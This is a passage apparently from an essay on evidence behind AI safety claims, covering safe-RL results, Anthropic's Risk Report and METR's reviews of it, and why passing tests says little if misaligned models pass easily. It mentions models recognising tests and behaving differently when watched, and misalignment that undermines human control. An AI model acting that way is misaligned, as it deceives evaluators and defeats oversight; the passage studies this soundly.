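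In their experiments, 91.04% of responses were safe when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% were safe with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. With Alpaca-7B, about one response in eleven therefore broke a constraint that the theoretical policy would almost surely meet. Even a perfect score on all 3,400 test prompts would only bound the failure rate on similar prompts at about 0.09%. A learned model also estimates the cost, so any harmful response it fails to detect counts as safe. Ji and colleagues leave attempts to trick the model into unsafe responses for future work.

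Bengio and colleagues treat the probability of harm as unknown and bound it from data, whereas Ji and colleagues take the measure of harm as given and look for responses that satisfy it. A guarantee like Ji and colleagues' could support an immediate decision, since it doesn't require waiting for an unknown N, but only if the measure of harm is accurate.

### What current release decisions rest on

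Companies that develop advanced AI models must make such decisions without a proven bound on harm. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even for a period of months.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on several claims, including that severe misalignment present in all contexts but undetected is "very unlikely". It supports this claim with experience of earlier models, features of the training process and the results of alignment tests. It lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, and behave differently as a result, the tests are not a fair sample of their behaviour in use.

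Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for the evaluation organisation METR. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

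The more likely a misaligned model is to pass an assessment, the less we can learn from a pass. Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerously misaligned is 10%, and that a safe model always passes. A pass lowers the probability of misalignment only to about 9% if a misaligned model would pass 90% of the time, but to about 0.1% if it would pass 1% of the time.

An argument from limited capabilities needs an upper bound on what a model can do, which is also becoming hard to obtain. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't establish such a bound from the results. It judged, partly from trends in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background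 trends and information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

Outsiders often can't check such judgments. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence and let it publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.
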